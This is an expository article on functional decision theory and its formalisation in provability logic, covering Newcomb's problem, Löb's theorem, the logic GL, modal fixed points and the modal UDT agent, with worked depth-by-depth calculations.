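# Functional decision theory in provability logic and the limits of modal fixed points

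## Functional decision theory and the logic of provability

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice which says that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent should choose the output that leads to the best result, given that everything computing the function will produce the same output, whether that is the agent itself, a copy of it, or someone predicting it. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the theory its standard statement in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

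Provability logic is a formal system for reasoning about what a mathematical theory can prove, including what it can prove about its own proofs. In 2014, Vladimir Slepnev proposed using it to restate updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT that picks the policy that is best as judged before any observation. Benja Fallenstein and others developed the proposal into an algorithm called modal UDT, which goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably implies one of them. Researchers still disagree about whether such a proof is a good interpretation of "what would happen if I did this".

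### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time so far has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted one-boxing, and has left it empty otherwise.

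| | Box B full | Box B empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by how good the news of having taken them would be. Given that the agent one-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Given that it two-boxes, the probability falls to 0.01 and the expected payoff falls to $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box.

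Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they cause. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in box B, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever the probability that box B is full. A CDT agent therefore takes both. Because the predictor can follow this reasoning too, the agent usually finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000.

An FDT agent takes one box, as an EDT agent does, but for a different reason. The predictor is reliable because she has an accurate model of the agent, so the agent's decision function in effect runs twice, once in the agent and once in her head. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two to working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum. When the agent imagines its function returning "two boxes", it has to imagine the prediction changing too.

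The expected values match EDT's, but the two theories disagree in the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smokers get lung cancer more often than others, but only because a hidden lesion causes both the cancer and the love of smoking. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding death by cancer at $1,000,000. The standard EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke because the lesion does not compute anyone's decision function, so a different decision would not change it. Some versions of EDT also smoke here, but they take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the prediction and the decision function *subjunctive dependence*, and the lesion does not have this relation to the decision function.

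Causal decision theorists such as James Joyce answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she pays for a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can get the money by being a predictable one-boxer. The logic below addresses the narrower question of what FDT's instruction means when one tries to compute with it, and does not settle this dispute.

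### The formula and what it leaves open

All three theories maximise expected utility, and they differ in how the agent builds the hypothetical scenario for each action. Let P be the agent's probability distribution, x its observations, V the utility of the outcome, and G a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The three rules then select the action a as follows:

- EDT: argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
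- CDT: argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. The operation do(ACT = a) sets the variable ACT to a, recomputes everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. In CDT's graph for Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act to box B, so the operation does not change the box's contents.

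FDT applies the same surgery, but the variable inside its *do* operator represents a logical fact, the value of a certain function on a certain input. An FDT agent's model of the world must therefore include variables for mathematical facts, such as one for 6288 + 1048 that puts most of its probability on 7336. One of these variables represents the output of the FDT algorithm when run on this same model. This self-reference is not a problem, because the agent needs only a name for the output, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this variable to both the agent's act and the prediction, so setting it to "one box" gives a 0.99 probability that box B is full.

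Pearl explains how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no such account exists for arrows between logical facts. They first write FDT with an operator *true*(φ), meant to update P to a scenario in which the logical sentence φ holds, and then concede that nobody knows how to define it. Ordinary conditioning on φ also fails, because it lacks a definition of conditional probability that works when φ is logically false. Their formula avoids this problem by taking G as an input. They call finding the right G "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory".

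Working out what would happen if the agent's function returned a different output is hard because the supposition is logically impossible. If the function returns "one box", it does so necessarily, and a world where it returns "two boxes" is like a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares consider letting the agent ask what would happen if it used a *different* function, which is at least possible. But the predictor is predicting the function the agent really has, so the agent would have to imagine her predicting as though that function behaved like the other one, which is again impossible. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what follows if an unsettled conjecture is false. That is some evidence that usable heuristics exist, but it doesn't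 supply one.

One way to fill this gap is to replace the graph's arrows with proofs. Suppose that the agent, the predictor and the rule for filling the boxes are all computer programs. Then "the agent takes one box" and "the payoff is $1,000,000" are claims about what programs output, and arithmetic can express such claims. It can also express "if the agent takes one box, the payoff is $1,000,000", which either has a proof from the standard axioms or does not. But an agent that acts on such proofs is itself one of the programs they are about, so the approach depends on knowing how provability behaves when sentences refer to their own provability.

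### Peano arithmetic, Gödel and Löb

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. It consists of a few rules for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus induction. PA proves that 6288 + 1048 = 7336. It also proves the output of any program that halts, since a finished computation reduces to a finite calculation.

Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so we can give each a code number and turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Let Proof(p, x) be the arithmetical formula expressing that p codes a PA proof of the formula with code x. The *provability predicate* is the formula "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)". Logicians write □A for this predicate applied to the code of A, and read it as "A is provable in PA". For example, □(1 + 1 = 2) is true because there is a PA proof of 1 + 1 = 2.

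Martin Löb isolated three facts about □ in the 1950s, and nearly everything else follows from them:

- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- PA proves □A → □□A.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains why the three derivability conditions hold. If a proof of A exists, PA can check its code number step by step, and so prove that A is provable. Joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding one line makes a proof of B. The third condition, that PA proves □A → □□A, requires carrying out the first argument inside PA itself, which takes about a dozen tedious pages.

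The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and ⊤ stands for a trivial truth. The sentence ¬□⊥ then means that PA is consistent. **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem** states that if PA is consistent, PA does not prove ¬□⊥. So although PA proves that 0 ≠ 1, it does not prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1.

PA never proves a sentence of the form ¬□A. Since a contradiction implies everything, PA proves □⊥ → □A for any A, and so also ¬□A → ¬□⊥. If PA could prove that any sentence is unprovable, it would therefore prove its own consistency. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) relies on this in its study of programs that play games by reading each other's code. One of these programs defects against every opponent. PA proves that this program defects, but does not prove that there is no proof of its cooperating. An agent that reasons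 in PA can find proofs but can never establish that an unlimited search for one will fail.

**Löb's theorem** concerns sentences of the form □A → A, or "if A is provable, then A is true". Löb showed that PA proves such a sentence only when it also proves A. For example, PA does not prove that if 1 + 1 = 3 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 3.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma, which guarantees that for any property expressible in arithmetic, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Suppose PA proves □A → A.

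1. By the diagonal lemma, take a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ (□S → A).
2. From the left-to-right half, Löb's facts give □S → (□□S → □A).
3. PA also proves □S → □□S, and so it proves □S → □A.
4. Together with the assumption □A → A, this gives □S → A.
5. But □S → A is equivalent to S, so PA proves S, and hence □S.
6. By step 4, PA proves A.

Schwarz points out that Löb's theorem resembles Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" appears to prove that he does. Replacing truth with provability turns the paradox into a theorem, whose extra premise, □A → A, blocks the proof that Santa Claus exists. Gödel's second theorem is the special case where A is ⊥, because ¬□⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥ are equivalent.

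### The logic GL

The argument above used nothing except □ and the ordinary connectives. GL, named after Gödel and Löb, is the logic of exactly this fragment. Its formulas contain letters p, q and so on, the connectives, and □. Its axioms are the tautologies of propositional logic plus two schemes:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

The rules of inference in GL are modus ponens and the rule that takes any theorem A to □A. The second axiom scheme, □(□A → A) → □A, is Löb's theorem stated inside the system. □A → □□A follows from these axioms and rules, but □A → A does not, and adding it would make GL inconsistent. □⊥ → ⊥ would then be a theorem, and so would □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's scheme would then yield □⊥, from which ⊥ would follow.

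To translate a formula of GL into arithmetic, one replaces each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and reads □ as PA's provability predicate. GL is *sound* for PA, meaning that if GL proves a formula, PA proves all its translations. In 1976, Robert Solovay proved the much harder converse, *completeness*, which means that if PA proves every translation of a formula, GL proves the formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the logic captures exactly what many theories of arithmetic can express "by propositional means about their own provability predicate". In *A primer on provability logic*, written for researchers working on these agents, Fallenstein therefore notes that nobody needs to memorise the axioms, since one can argue informally about PA and carry the conclusion over to GL.

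The advantage of GL over PA is that GL is decidable. An algorithm can determine whether GL proves any given formula, but no algorithm can determine whether PA proves any given sentence of arithmetic. *Modal logic as a decision procedure for the PA provability predicate* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes the proof of Löb's theorem as, in a way, the last metamathematical proof one has to do by hand. After that, a machine can answer every question that can be stated in the language of GL.

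Deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the formula's length, but the problem is as hard as any other that can be solved within such a memory limit. Known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, notes that formulas with a single letter are already this hard, whereas *closed* formulas, which have no letters, take only polynomial time. *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (2020) states that closed formulas remain PSPACE-complete in the minimal modal logic K, which lacks Löb's scheme. Fallenstein thought that PSPACE-completeness "sounds pretty bad" but might not matter for formulas as short as the ones in use, and two of the 2014 paper's authors had by then written a program that checked its examples.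 The polynomial-time result for closed formulas further supports her optimism, since the sentences that determine what an agent does are closed.

### Fixed points

If an agent acts on what it can prove about its own action, then the sentence p, "the agent takes this action", is equivalent to a formula F(p) about provability that contains p. In general, an equivalence p ↔ F(p) may have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or may be satisfied by every sentence, as with p ↔ p. Requiring F to be *modalized* in p, meaning that p occurs in F only inside a □, rules out both problems.

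Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the **fixed-point theorem** in 1975. If F(p) is modalized in p, then there is a formula H, containing neither p nor any letter absent from F, such that GL proves H ↔ F(H). H is unique up to provable equivalence, meaning that if GL also proves H′ ↔ F(H′), it proves H ↔ H′. A self-referential definition of this kind therefore has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and there are algorithms that find it.

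When F has just one outermost □, Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* gives a two-step recipe. The first step replaces the boxed part of F with ⊤ and simplifies. The second substitutes the result for p in the original F. Three equations illustrate the recipe.

For p ↔ □p, replacing □p on the right-hand side by ⊤ leaves ⊤. Substituting ⊤ for p in □p then gives □⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤, so the fixed point is ⊤. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence equivalent to its own provability, and it does. Löb's theorem gives the same result directly, since PA proves □p → p.

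For **p ↔ ¬□p**, replacing □p with ⊤ in ¬□p gives ¬⊤, which is ⊥. Substituting ⊥ for p in ¬□p then gives ¬□⊥. Here p is the sentence from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which is equivalent to its own unprovability and also to the consistency of PA. It is true, but PA does not prove it.

For p ↔ □¬p, replacing □¬p with ⊤ leaves ⊤. Substituting ⊤ for p in □¬p then gives □¬⊤, which is equivalent to □⊥. So a sentence equivalent to its own refutability is equivalent to the claim that PA is inconsistent. This claim is false, but PA cannot refute it, because a refutation would prove ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA.

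If each of these three sentences meant that a different agent acts, the agent in the Henkin case would act, and PA would prove that it does. The agent in the Gödel case would also act, but PA could not prove it. The agent in the last case would not act, and PA could not prove that either.

Uniqueness also holds outside GL. Barasz and colleagues show that if PA proves that two sentences of arithmetic satisfy the same modal equation, then PA proves the sentences equivalent, however they were constructed. Two agents whose programs satisfy the same modal equation therefore do the same thing, even if the programs have different code numbers or different programmers. The theorem also covers systems of equations pᵢ ↔ Fᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ), for i from 1 to n, as long as every pᵢ occurs only inside boxes. This form is needed when an agent has more than two actions or when two agents reason about each other.

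If GL proves A ↔ B, one may replace A with B anywhere, even inside a □. It is easy to break this rule by replacing A with B merely because both are true. The sentences ⊤ and ¬□⊥ are both true, but □⊤ is true and □¬□⊥ is false.

### Evaluating formulas world by world

There is another way to solve such equations, and it scales better by hand. Logicians interpret GL with *possible worlds*, arranged so that □A holds at a world when A holds at every world accessible from it. For closed formulas a single chain of worlds is enough. Number them 0, 1, 2 and so on, and call the number the *depth*. Connectives work as usual at each depth, and there is one further rule:

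□A is true at depth n exactly when A is true at every depth below n.

No depth lies below 0, so every □A is true at depth 0, even □⊥. Depth 0 resembles a situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. PA is in fact consistent, but it cannot prove this, so depth 0 has to stay in the calculation.

The earlier example, p ↔ ¬□p, can be evaluated one depth at a time. At depth 0, □p is true, so p is false. At any later depth, □p requires p to be true at all lower depths. Since p is false at depth 0, □p is false and p is true. The values of p are therefore false, true, true, true and so on. Those of □⊥ are true, false, false, false and so on, so p matches ¬□⊥ at every depth, which is the answer the recipe gave.

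| Formula | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | In arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | false |
| p, where p ↔ □p | true | true | true | true | true |
| p, where p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | true | true |
| p, where p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | true | false | true | true | true |

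GL and PA each prove a closed formula exactly when it is true at every depth. The formula is true in arithmetic exactly when the value its row settles on is true. The formula in the bottom row expresses the claim that if PA proves its own inconsistency, then PA is inconsistent. It settles on true but fails at depth 1, so it is true but PA does not prove it. Löb's theorem gives the same result, since a proof of the formula would give PA a proof of □⊥.

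The settled value is the truth because every closed formula of GL is equivalent to a Boolean combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, as Čačić and Kovač (2013) recall in *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL*. In arithmetic all of these are false, assuming that PA proves only truths. Far enough along the chain, all the ones that occur in a given combination are also false, so the combination has the same value there as in arithmetic.

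The calculation also stops quickly, because the truth value of a formula with n boxes stops changing by depth n. Every boxed subformula is true at depth 0, and once it turns false it stays false. If none of them changes from one depth to the next, none changes after that. The logician Harvey Friedman had asked whether any algorithm can decide the truth of closed statements built from consistency claims. George Boolos took up the question in *On deciding the truth of certain statements involving the notion of consistency*, and the chain provides such an algorithm.

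The same table also shows what theories somewhat stronger than PA can prove. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+n proves a closed formula exactly when the formula is true at every depth from n onwards. For example, PA+1 proves ¬□⊥, and PA+2 proves the formula in the bottom row. GL can express provability in these theories without new symbols. For example, "PA+1 proves A" is written □(¬□⊥ → A).

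The chain is enough when an equation defines each letter. Formulas with undefined letters require branching trees of worlds, which make the computation exponential.

### What GL cannot express

The formula □A means that a proof of A exists. It does not specify the proof's position, so GL cannot express which of two proofs comes first.

*Incompleteness is beyond the logic of provability* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) explains that incompleteness itself depends on comparing which proof comes first. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove Gödel's sentence G, but consistency alone does not rule out a refutation of G, contrary to the usual account. G is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so a refutation of G is a proof of □⊥, and at depth 1 in the table, PA is consistent (□⊥ is false) while □□⊥ is true. J. B. Rosser closed this gap in the 1930s with a sentence R that is false if a proof of R comes first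 in an ordered list of all PA proofs, and true if a refutation of R comes first. PA together with the assumption of its own consistency proves that R is neither provable nor refutable, but GL cannot express which proof comes first.

Logicians have extended GL with an operator for the order of proofs. The extended logic is still decidable, but it loses the uniqueness of fixed points. In 1979 David Guaspari and Solovay showed that whether all Rosser sentences are equivalent depends on the choice of proof predicate, that is, on details of how one codes and lists proofs. Solovay added in *Rosser sentences*, a later posting to a logicians' mailing list, that their paper sheds no light on "natural" Rosser sentences and that he had no idea how to define "natural". This is a restriction for decision theory, because an agent with the rule "do whatever the first proof I find recommends" falls outside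 GL, and what it does may depend on the order in which it lists proofs.

GL also does not represent the length of proofs. The agents it describes search for proofs without limit, and no computer can finish such a search when no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues answer that bounded versions of Löb's theorem exist, so a program that checks all proofs up to a sufficiently large length behaves as the unbounded theory predicts. They add that such programs are often very inefficient.

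GL also lacks quantifiers, so it cannot express "for every opponent" or "for every number". Adding them removes most of what makes GL useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the straightforward quantified version loses the fixed-point property and is no longer complete for PA. In 1986 Valery Vardanyan proved that no reasonable list of axioms can capture the valid principles of provability in the language with quantifiers.

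## The case that a fixed point can compute the decision

GL has no quantifiers and cannot express which proof comes first, but many standard decision problems can be stated without quantifiers or proof order. They involve a few actions, a few outcomes, and an agent that checks which action provably leads to which outcome. Slepnev first built such an agent as a computer program and later turned it into a formula. Starting with the program makes it easier to see what the formulas describe.

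### An agent program inside a universe program

In December 2011 Slepnev published *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, crediting the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. The model has a universe program U, which computes a payoff, and an agent program A, which U calls as a subprogram and which returns an action. A has access to the source code of both. For Newcomb's problem, U does three things:

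1. It puts $1,000 in the transparent box.
2. It runs A. If A returns "one box", U puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and otherwise it leaves that box empty.
3. It runs A again. If A returns "one box", U pays out the opaque box, and otherwise it pays out both.

The predictor is step 2. She cannot be wrong, because she runs the same program whose output she is predicting.

A cannot find out what U will pay by running it. U would run A, A would run U, and neither would ever finish. So A looks for proofs about U instead. To learn whether a proof exists, it consults a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program ever stops. Take a program that goes through all PA proofs and stops when it reaches a proof of some sentence. It stops exactly when the sentence is provable, so a halting oracle can answer every question about provability in PA. With the oracle's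 help, A follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that A does not take some action, take that action.
2. For every action, find a payoff u such that PA proves "if A takes this action, U returns u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Nesov contributed the chicken rule used in step 1. It excludes proofs that hold only because the agent does not take the action.

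Slepnev shows in two steps that this agent takes one box. First, PA proves that U returns $1,000,000 if A one-boxes and $1,000 if A two-boxes. Both facts follow from U's code alone. Second, PA proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it also proved that one-boxing yields $42. One-boxing cannot yield both $42 and $1,000,000, so PA would prove that A does not one-box. The chicken rule would then make A one-box, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Assuming that PA proves only truths, this cannot happen, and the same argument covers two-boxing. A therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

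Slepnev had also tried agents without an oracle. One searched all proofs up to a fixed length, but nothing in the universe program determines that length, and he called it "a magic constant in the code". An agent that searches without a limit and stops at the first proof it finds may stop at a worthless one. The oracle removes both problems, but no computer can run the resulting agent.

### From a program to a formula

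In 2014 Slepnev, writing as cousin_it in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (reposted in 2017), reduced the model to one line of provability logic. Let A be the sentence "the agent acts" and B the sentence "the good outcome occurs". The agent acts exactly when PA proves that acting implies the good outcome:

A ↔ □(A → B)

B can be any formula, including one that contains A. Since A occurs on the right only inside □, the fixed-point theorem guarantees that for each B there is exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence.

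Slepnev works out four choices of B. To picture them, suppose that acting means pressing a button and that the agent wants a lamp to be lit. If B is ⊤, the lamp is lit whether or not the agent presses the button. If B is ⊥, the lamp is broken. If B is A, the button turns the lamp on, and if B is ¬A, the button turns it off.

| B | The equation becomes | Solution for A | Does the agent press? | Is the lamp lit? |
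| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ⊤ | A ↔ □⊤ | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ⊥ | A ↔ □¬A | □⊥ | no | no |
| A | A ↔ □⊤ | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ¬A | A ↔ □¬A | □⊥ | no | yes |

When the button turns the lamp on, A → B is A → A, which PA proves trivially, so the agent presses. When the button turns the lamp off, A → B is A → ¬A, which is equivalent to ¬A. The agent then presses only if PA proves that it does not press. The solution is □⊥, the claim that PA is inconsistent. That claim is false, so the agent does not press and the lamp stays lit. The broken lamp leads to the same equation and the same behaviour, but no action could have lit it.

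So the lamp is lit in every case where it could be. The cases B = A and B = ¬A matter most, because the outcome in those cases depends on the act. The agent follows the same rule in both, but correctly presses in one and refrains in the other.

Slepnev calls this relation between act and outcome "logical causality". Ordinary causation does not apply to arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 2 does not cause 2 + 2 = 4. A and B are fixed sentences of arithmetic, each either true or false. When B is ¬A, B contains A, and A refers to B by its code number. The agent influences the outcome only through these links between the sentences. Abram Demski, another decision theory researcher, objected to the name in a comment on the post. He thought "logical causality" suggested a method that could answer any mathematical what-if, such as "What if π = 3?", whereas Slepnev's method only considers what follows from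 the agent's own actions.

The one-line formula tests only what follows from acting, and the agent refrains whenever that test fails. Slepnev's general version considers every option. The agent collects all the provable sentences of the form "if I do this, that happens", and picks the option that leads to the outcome it likes best. For a single button and a single lamp, the formula becomes

A ↔ □(A → B) ∨ (□(A → ¬B) ∧ ¬□(¬A → B))

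The agent presses if PA proves that pressing lights the lamp. It also presses if PA proves that pressing leaves the lamp dark but does not prove that refraining lights it. The second condition is only a tie-break. If neither option provably lights the lamp, the agent takes the first option for which PA proves an outcome.

The general version also handles agents that set several switches at once. Slepnev's example has two switches and a good outcome that occurs only when the first is on and the second is off. PA proves that this setting produces the good outcome, so the agent will choose some setting that provably does. It cannot choose any other setting, because the good outcome would then not occur and PA would have proved a falsehood. This argument assumes that PA is sound. PA cannot prove its own soundness, so the agent could not give the argument in PA, but someone reasoning about the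 agent from outside can.

### Universes, agents and decision problems

Slepnev described his general agent as an algorithm and left the choice of outcomes open. Fallenstein, at first in a reply to the post, turned the ingredients into definitions that separate the agent from its surroundings:

- A **modal universe** is a list of closed formulas U₁, …, Uₙ, where Uⱼ means that the outcome at preference level j occurs. Level 1 is the best and level n the worst, and outcomes the agent likes equally share a level.
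- A **modal agent** is a list of closed formulas A₁, …, Aₘ, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i.
- A **modal decision problem** is a universe with a slot for an agent. It is a list of formulas P₁, …, Pₙ in the letters a₁, …, aₘ.
- A **modal decision theory** is an agent with a slot for a universe. It is a list of formulas T₁, …, Tₘ in the letters u₁, …, uₙ, all of which occur only inside □.

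GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true. Barasz and colleagues use "modal agent" more narrowly, to mean a player whose formula is about what its opponent does.

To put a decision theory into a decision problem, one substitutes each for the other's letters. The agent's actions have to satisfy

Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P₁(A₁, …, Aₘ), …, Pₙ(A₁, …, Aₘ)), for i from 1 to m

Whatever the decision problem, all its letters end up inside the boxes of the decision theory, so the fixed-point theorem for systems of equations applies and the solution is unique up to provable equivalence. The formulas of the decision theory are provably exclusive and exhaustive, so the agent takes exactly one action. Substituting the solution into P₁, …, Pₙ gives exactly one outcome.

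Only the decision theory has to keep its letters inside □. Fallenstein explains the difference in terms of programs. The universe can run the agent to see what it does, as U runs A in Slepnev's model, and a letter outside □ represents this. The agent cannot run the universe without starting an endless regress, so it has to reason about the universe abstractly, which □ represents.

Without the restriction, an agent's equation can have no solution or more than one. Suppose the universe turns the lamp on exactly when the agent presses. An agent that could run the universe and press exactly when the lamp turned out to be off would have to satisfy a ↔ ¬a, which is impossible. An agent that pressed exactly when the lamp turned out to be on would only have to satisfy a ↔ a, which holds whether or not it presses. If the agents instead respond to what PA *proves* about the lamp, their equations are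 a ↔ □¬a and a ↔ □a, so the first agent does not press and the second does.

### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is one particular decision theory in this framework. As an algorithm, it runs as follows:

1. Go through the outcome levels from best to worst.
2. At each level j, go through the actions in a fixed order.
3. If PA proves "if I take action i, the outcome is at level j", take action i and stop.
4. If the search ends without finding such a proof, take the default action.

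The agent uses only the ranking of the outcomes, so its decision doesn't depend on how much better the best outcome is than the next.

To write this as a formula, put the pairs (j, i) in the order in which the algorithm tests them. The agent takes action i if, at some level j, PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ and proves none of the implications the algorithm tests earlier:

Aᵢ ↔ ⋁ⱼ ( □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) ∧ ⋀ ¬□(Aₖ → Uₗ) )

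The symbol ⋁ⱼ joins with "or" one clause for each level j, and ⋀ joins with "and" one clause for each pair (l, k) that comes before (j, i). The formula for the default action has an additional alternative, that PA proves none of the implications.

With two actions and two levels, and action 1 as the default, the algorithm tests A₁ → U₁, A₂ → U₁, A₁ → U₂ and A₂ → U₂ in that order. The formula for action 2 is then

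A₂ ↔ (□(A₂ → U₁) ∧ ¬□(A₁ → U₁)) ∨ (□(A₂ → U₂) ∧ ¬□(A₁ → U₁) ∧ ¬□(A₂ → U₁) ∧ ¬□(A₁ → U₂))

Exactly one action results. If PA proves none of the implications, only the default formula is true. Otherwise, there is an earliest pair (j, i) whose implication PA proves, and only Aᵢ is true. GL can carry out this argument, so the actions are provably exclusive, as the definition of a decision theory requires.

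"Earliest" here refers to the order of the agent's own questions. The agent asks whether any proof of the first implication exists, then whether any proof of the second exists, and so on. The order of the PA proofs themselves is irrelevant, and GL could not express it. Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule, but Demski pointed out that it contains one implicitly. An agent that could prove it would not take an action could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and so would want to take it.

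*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) states the same algorithm for programs and applies it to blackmail. A researcher has an agent's source code and a computer virus that, once released, will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release the virus only if the code makes her confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is released, a causal decision theorist pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so she releases it.

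The agent's best outcome is to lose nothing. Soares and Fallenstein have the algorithm test paying first. An agent that pays attracts the blackmail, so there is no proof that paying leads to losing nothing. The algorithm then tests refusing. The researcher does not blackmail an agent that refuses, and PA can prove this from the programs, so the agent refuses.

In provability logic, let a mean that the agent pays. The agent loses nothing exactly when it does not pay, so it first tests whether PA proves a → ¬a, which is equivalent to ¬a. If that test fails, it tests whether PA proves ¬a → ¬a, which always succeeds. The agent therefore pays exactly when PA proves ¬a, which gives the equation a ↔ □¬a. The solution is □⊥, which is false because PA is consistent, so the agent does not pay.

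### Newcomb's problem in full

Let a mean that the agent takes one box, so ¬a means it takes both. The predictor runs the agent, so the opaque box is full exactly when a is true. Suppose first that the decision problem lists only the two payoffs that can occur. The agent receives $1,000,000 exactly when a is true and $1,000 exactly when ¬a is true.

If the agent tests one-boxing first, it first checks whether PA proves "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". This sentence is a → a, which PA proves, so the agent takes one box. The solution is a ↔ ⊤, and PA proves that the agent one-boxes.

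This version leaves out the two payoffs that make the problem tempting in the first place. The full list has four:

| Payoff | What has to happen | Formula | Equivalent to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,001,000 | both boxes, opaque box full | ¬a ∧ a | ⊥ |
| $1,000,000 | one box, opaque box full | a ∧ a | a |
| $1,000 | both boxes, opaque box empty | ¬a ∧ ¬a | ¬a |
| $0 | one box, opaque box empty | a ∧ ¬a | ⊥ |

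The agent does not know in advance that $1,001,000 is out of reach, so it starts there. If it still tests one-boxing before two-boxing, its questions are as follows:

1. Does PA prove that one-boxing yields $1,001,000? This is a → ⊥, or ¬a. If PA proves it, take one box.
2. Does PA prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000? This is ¬a → ⊥, or a. If PA proves it, take both boxes.
3. Does PA prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000? This is a → a, which PA always proves. Take one box.

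The search never gets past question 3, so the default action plays no role. The agent one-boxes if the answer to question 1 is yes or the answer to question 2 is no:

a ↔ □¬a ∨ ¬□a

World-by-world evaluation solves this equation. At depth 0 every boxed formula is true, so the answer to question 1 is yes and the agent takes one box.

The agent one-boxes at depth 0, so at depth 1 □¬a is false and □a is true. The answer to question 1 is now no and the answer to question 2 is yes, so the agent takes both boxes.

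The agent one-boxes at depth 0 and two-boxes at depth 1. At depth 2, therefore, neither a nor ¬a holds at every lower depth, so □a and □¬a are both false, and the agent reaches question 3 and takes one box. Every later depth also has depths 0 and 1 below it, so the agent one-boxes at all of them. This settled value is the one that holds in arithmetic, so the agent takes one box and receives $1,000,000.

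At depth 1, the agent two-boxes because of a spurious counterfactual. It is provable there that the agent one-boxes, so "if I take both boxes, I get $1,001,000" is vacuously provable. In arithmetic, PA proves neither a nor ¬a, so no such proof misleads the agent. At every depth, a has the same truth value as □□⊥ → □⊥, so the agent one-boxes exactly if that sentence is true. PA does not prove the sentence, but PA+2 does.

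Two more cases arise if the agent tests two-boxing first. It begins by checking whether PA proves that two-boxing implies the best listed payoff. This implication is ¬a → a if the list has two payoffs and ¬a → ⊥ if it has four, and both are equivalent to a. If PA proves a, the agent takes both boxes. If not, it takes one box, because any remaining check that can succeed favours one-boxing. In both cases the equation is a ↔ ¬□a, so a is Gödel's sentence.

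| Payoffs listed | Tested first | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | In arithmetic | Weakest theory that proves it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| two | one-boxing | one | one | one | one | one box | PA |
| two | two-boxing | two | one | one | one | one box | PA+1 |
| four | one-boxing | one | two | one | one | one box | PA+2 |
| four | two-boxing | two | one | one | one | one box | PA+1 |

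The agent one-boxes in all four versions. The list of payoffs and the order of testing affect only how strong a theory has to be to prove that it one-boxes. The required strength can matter to a predictor who searches for proofs, but not to one who runs the agent.

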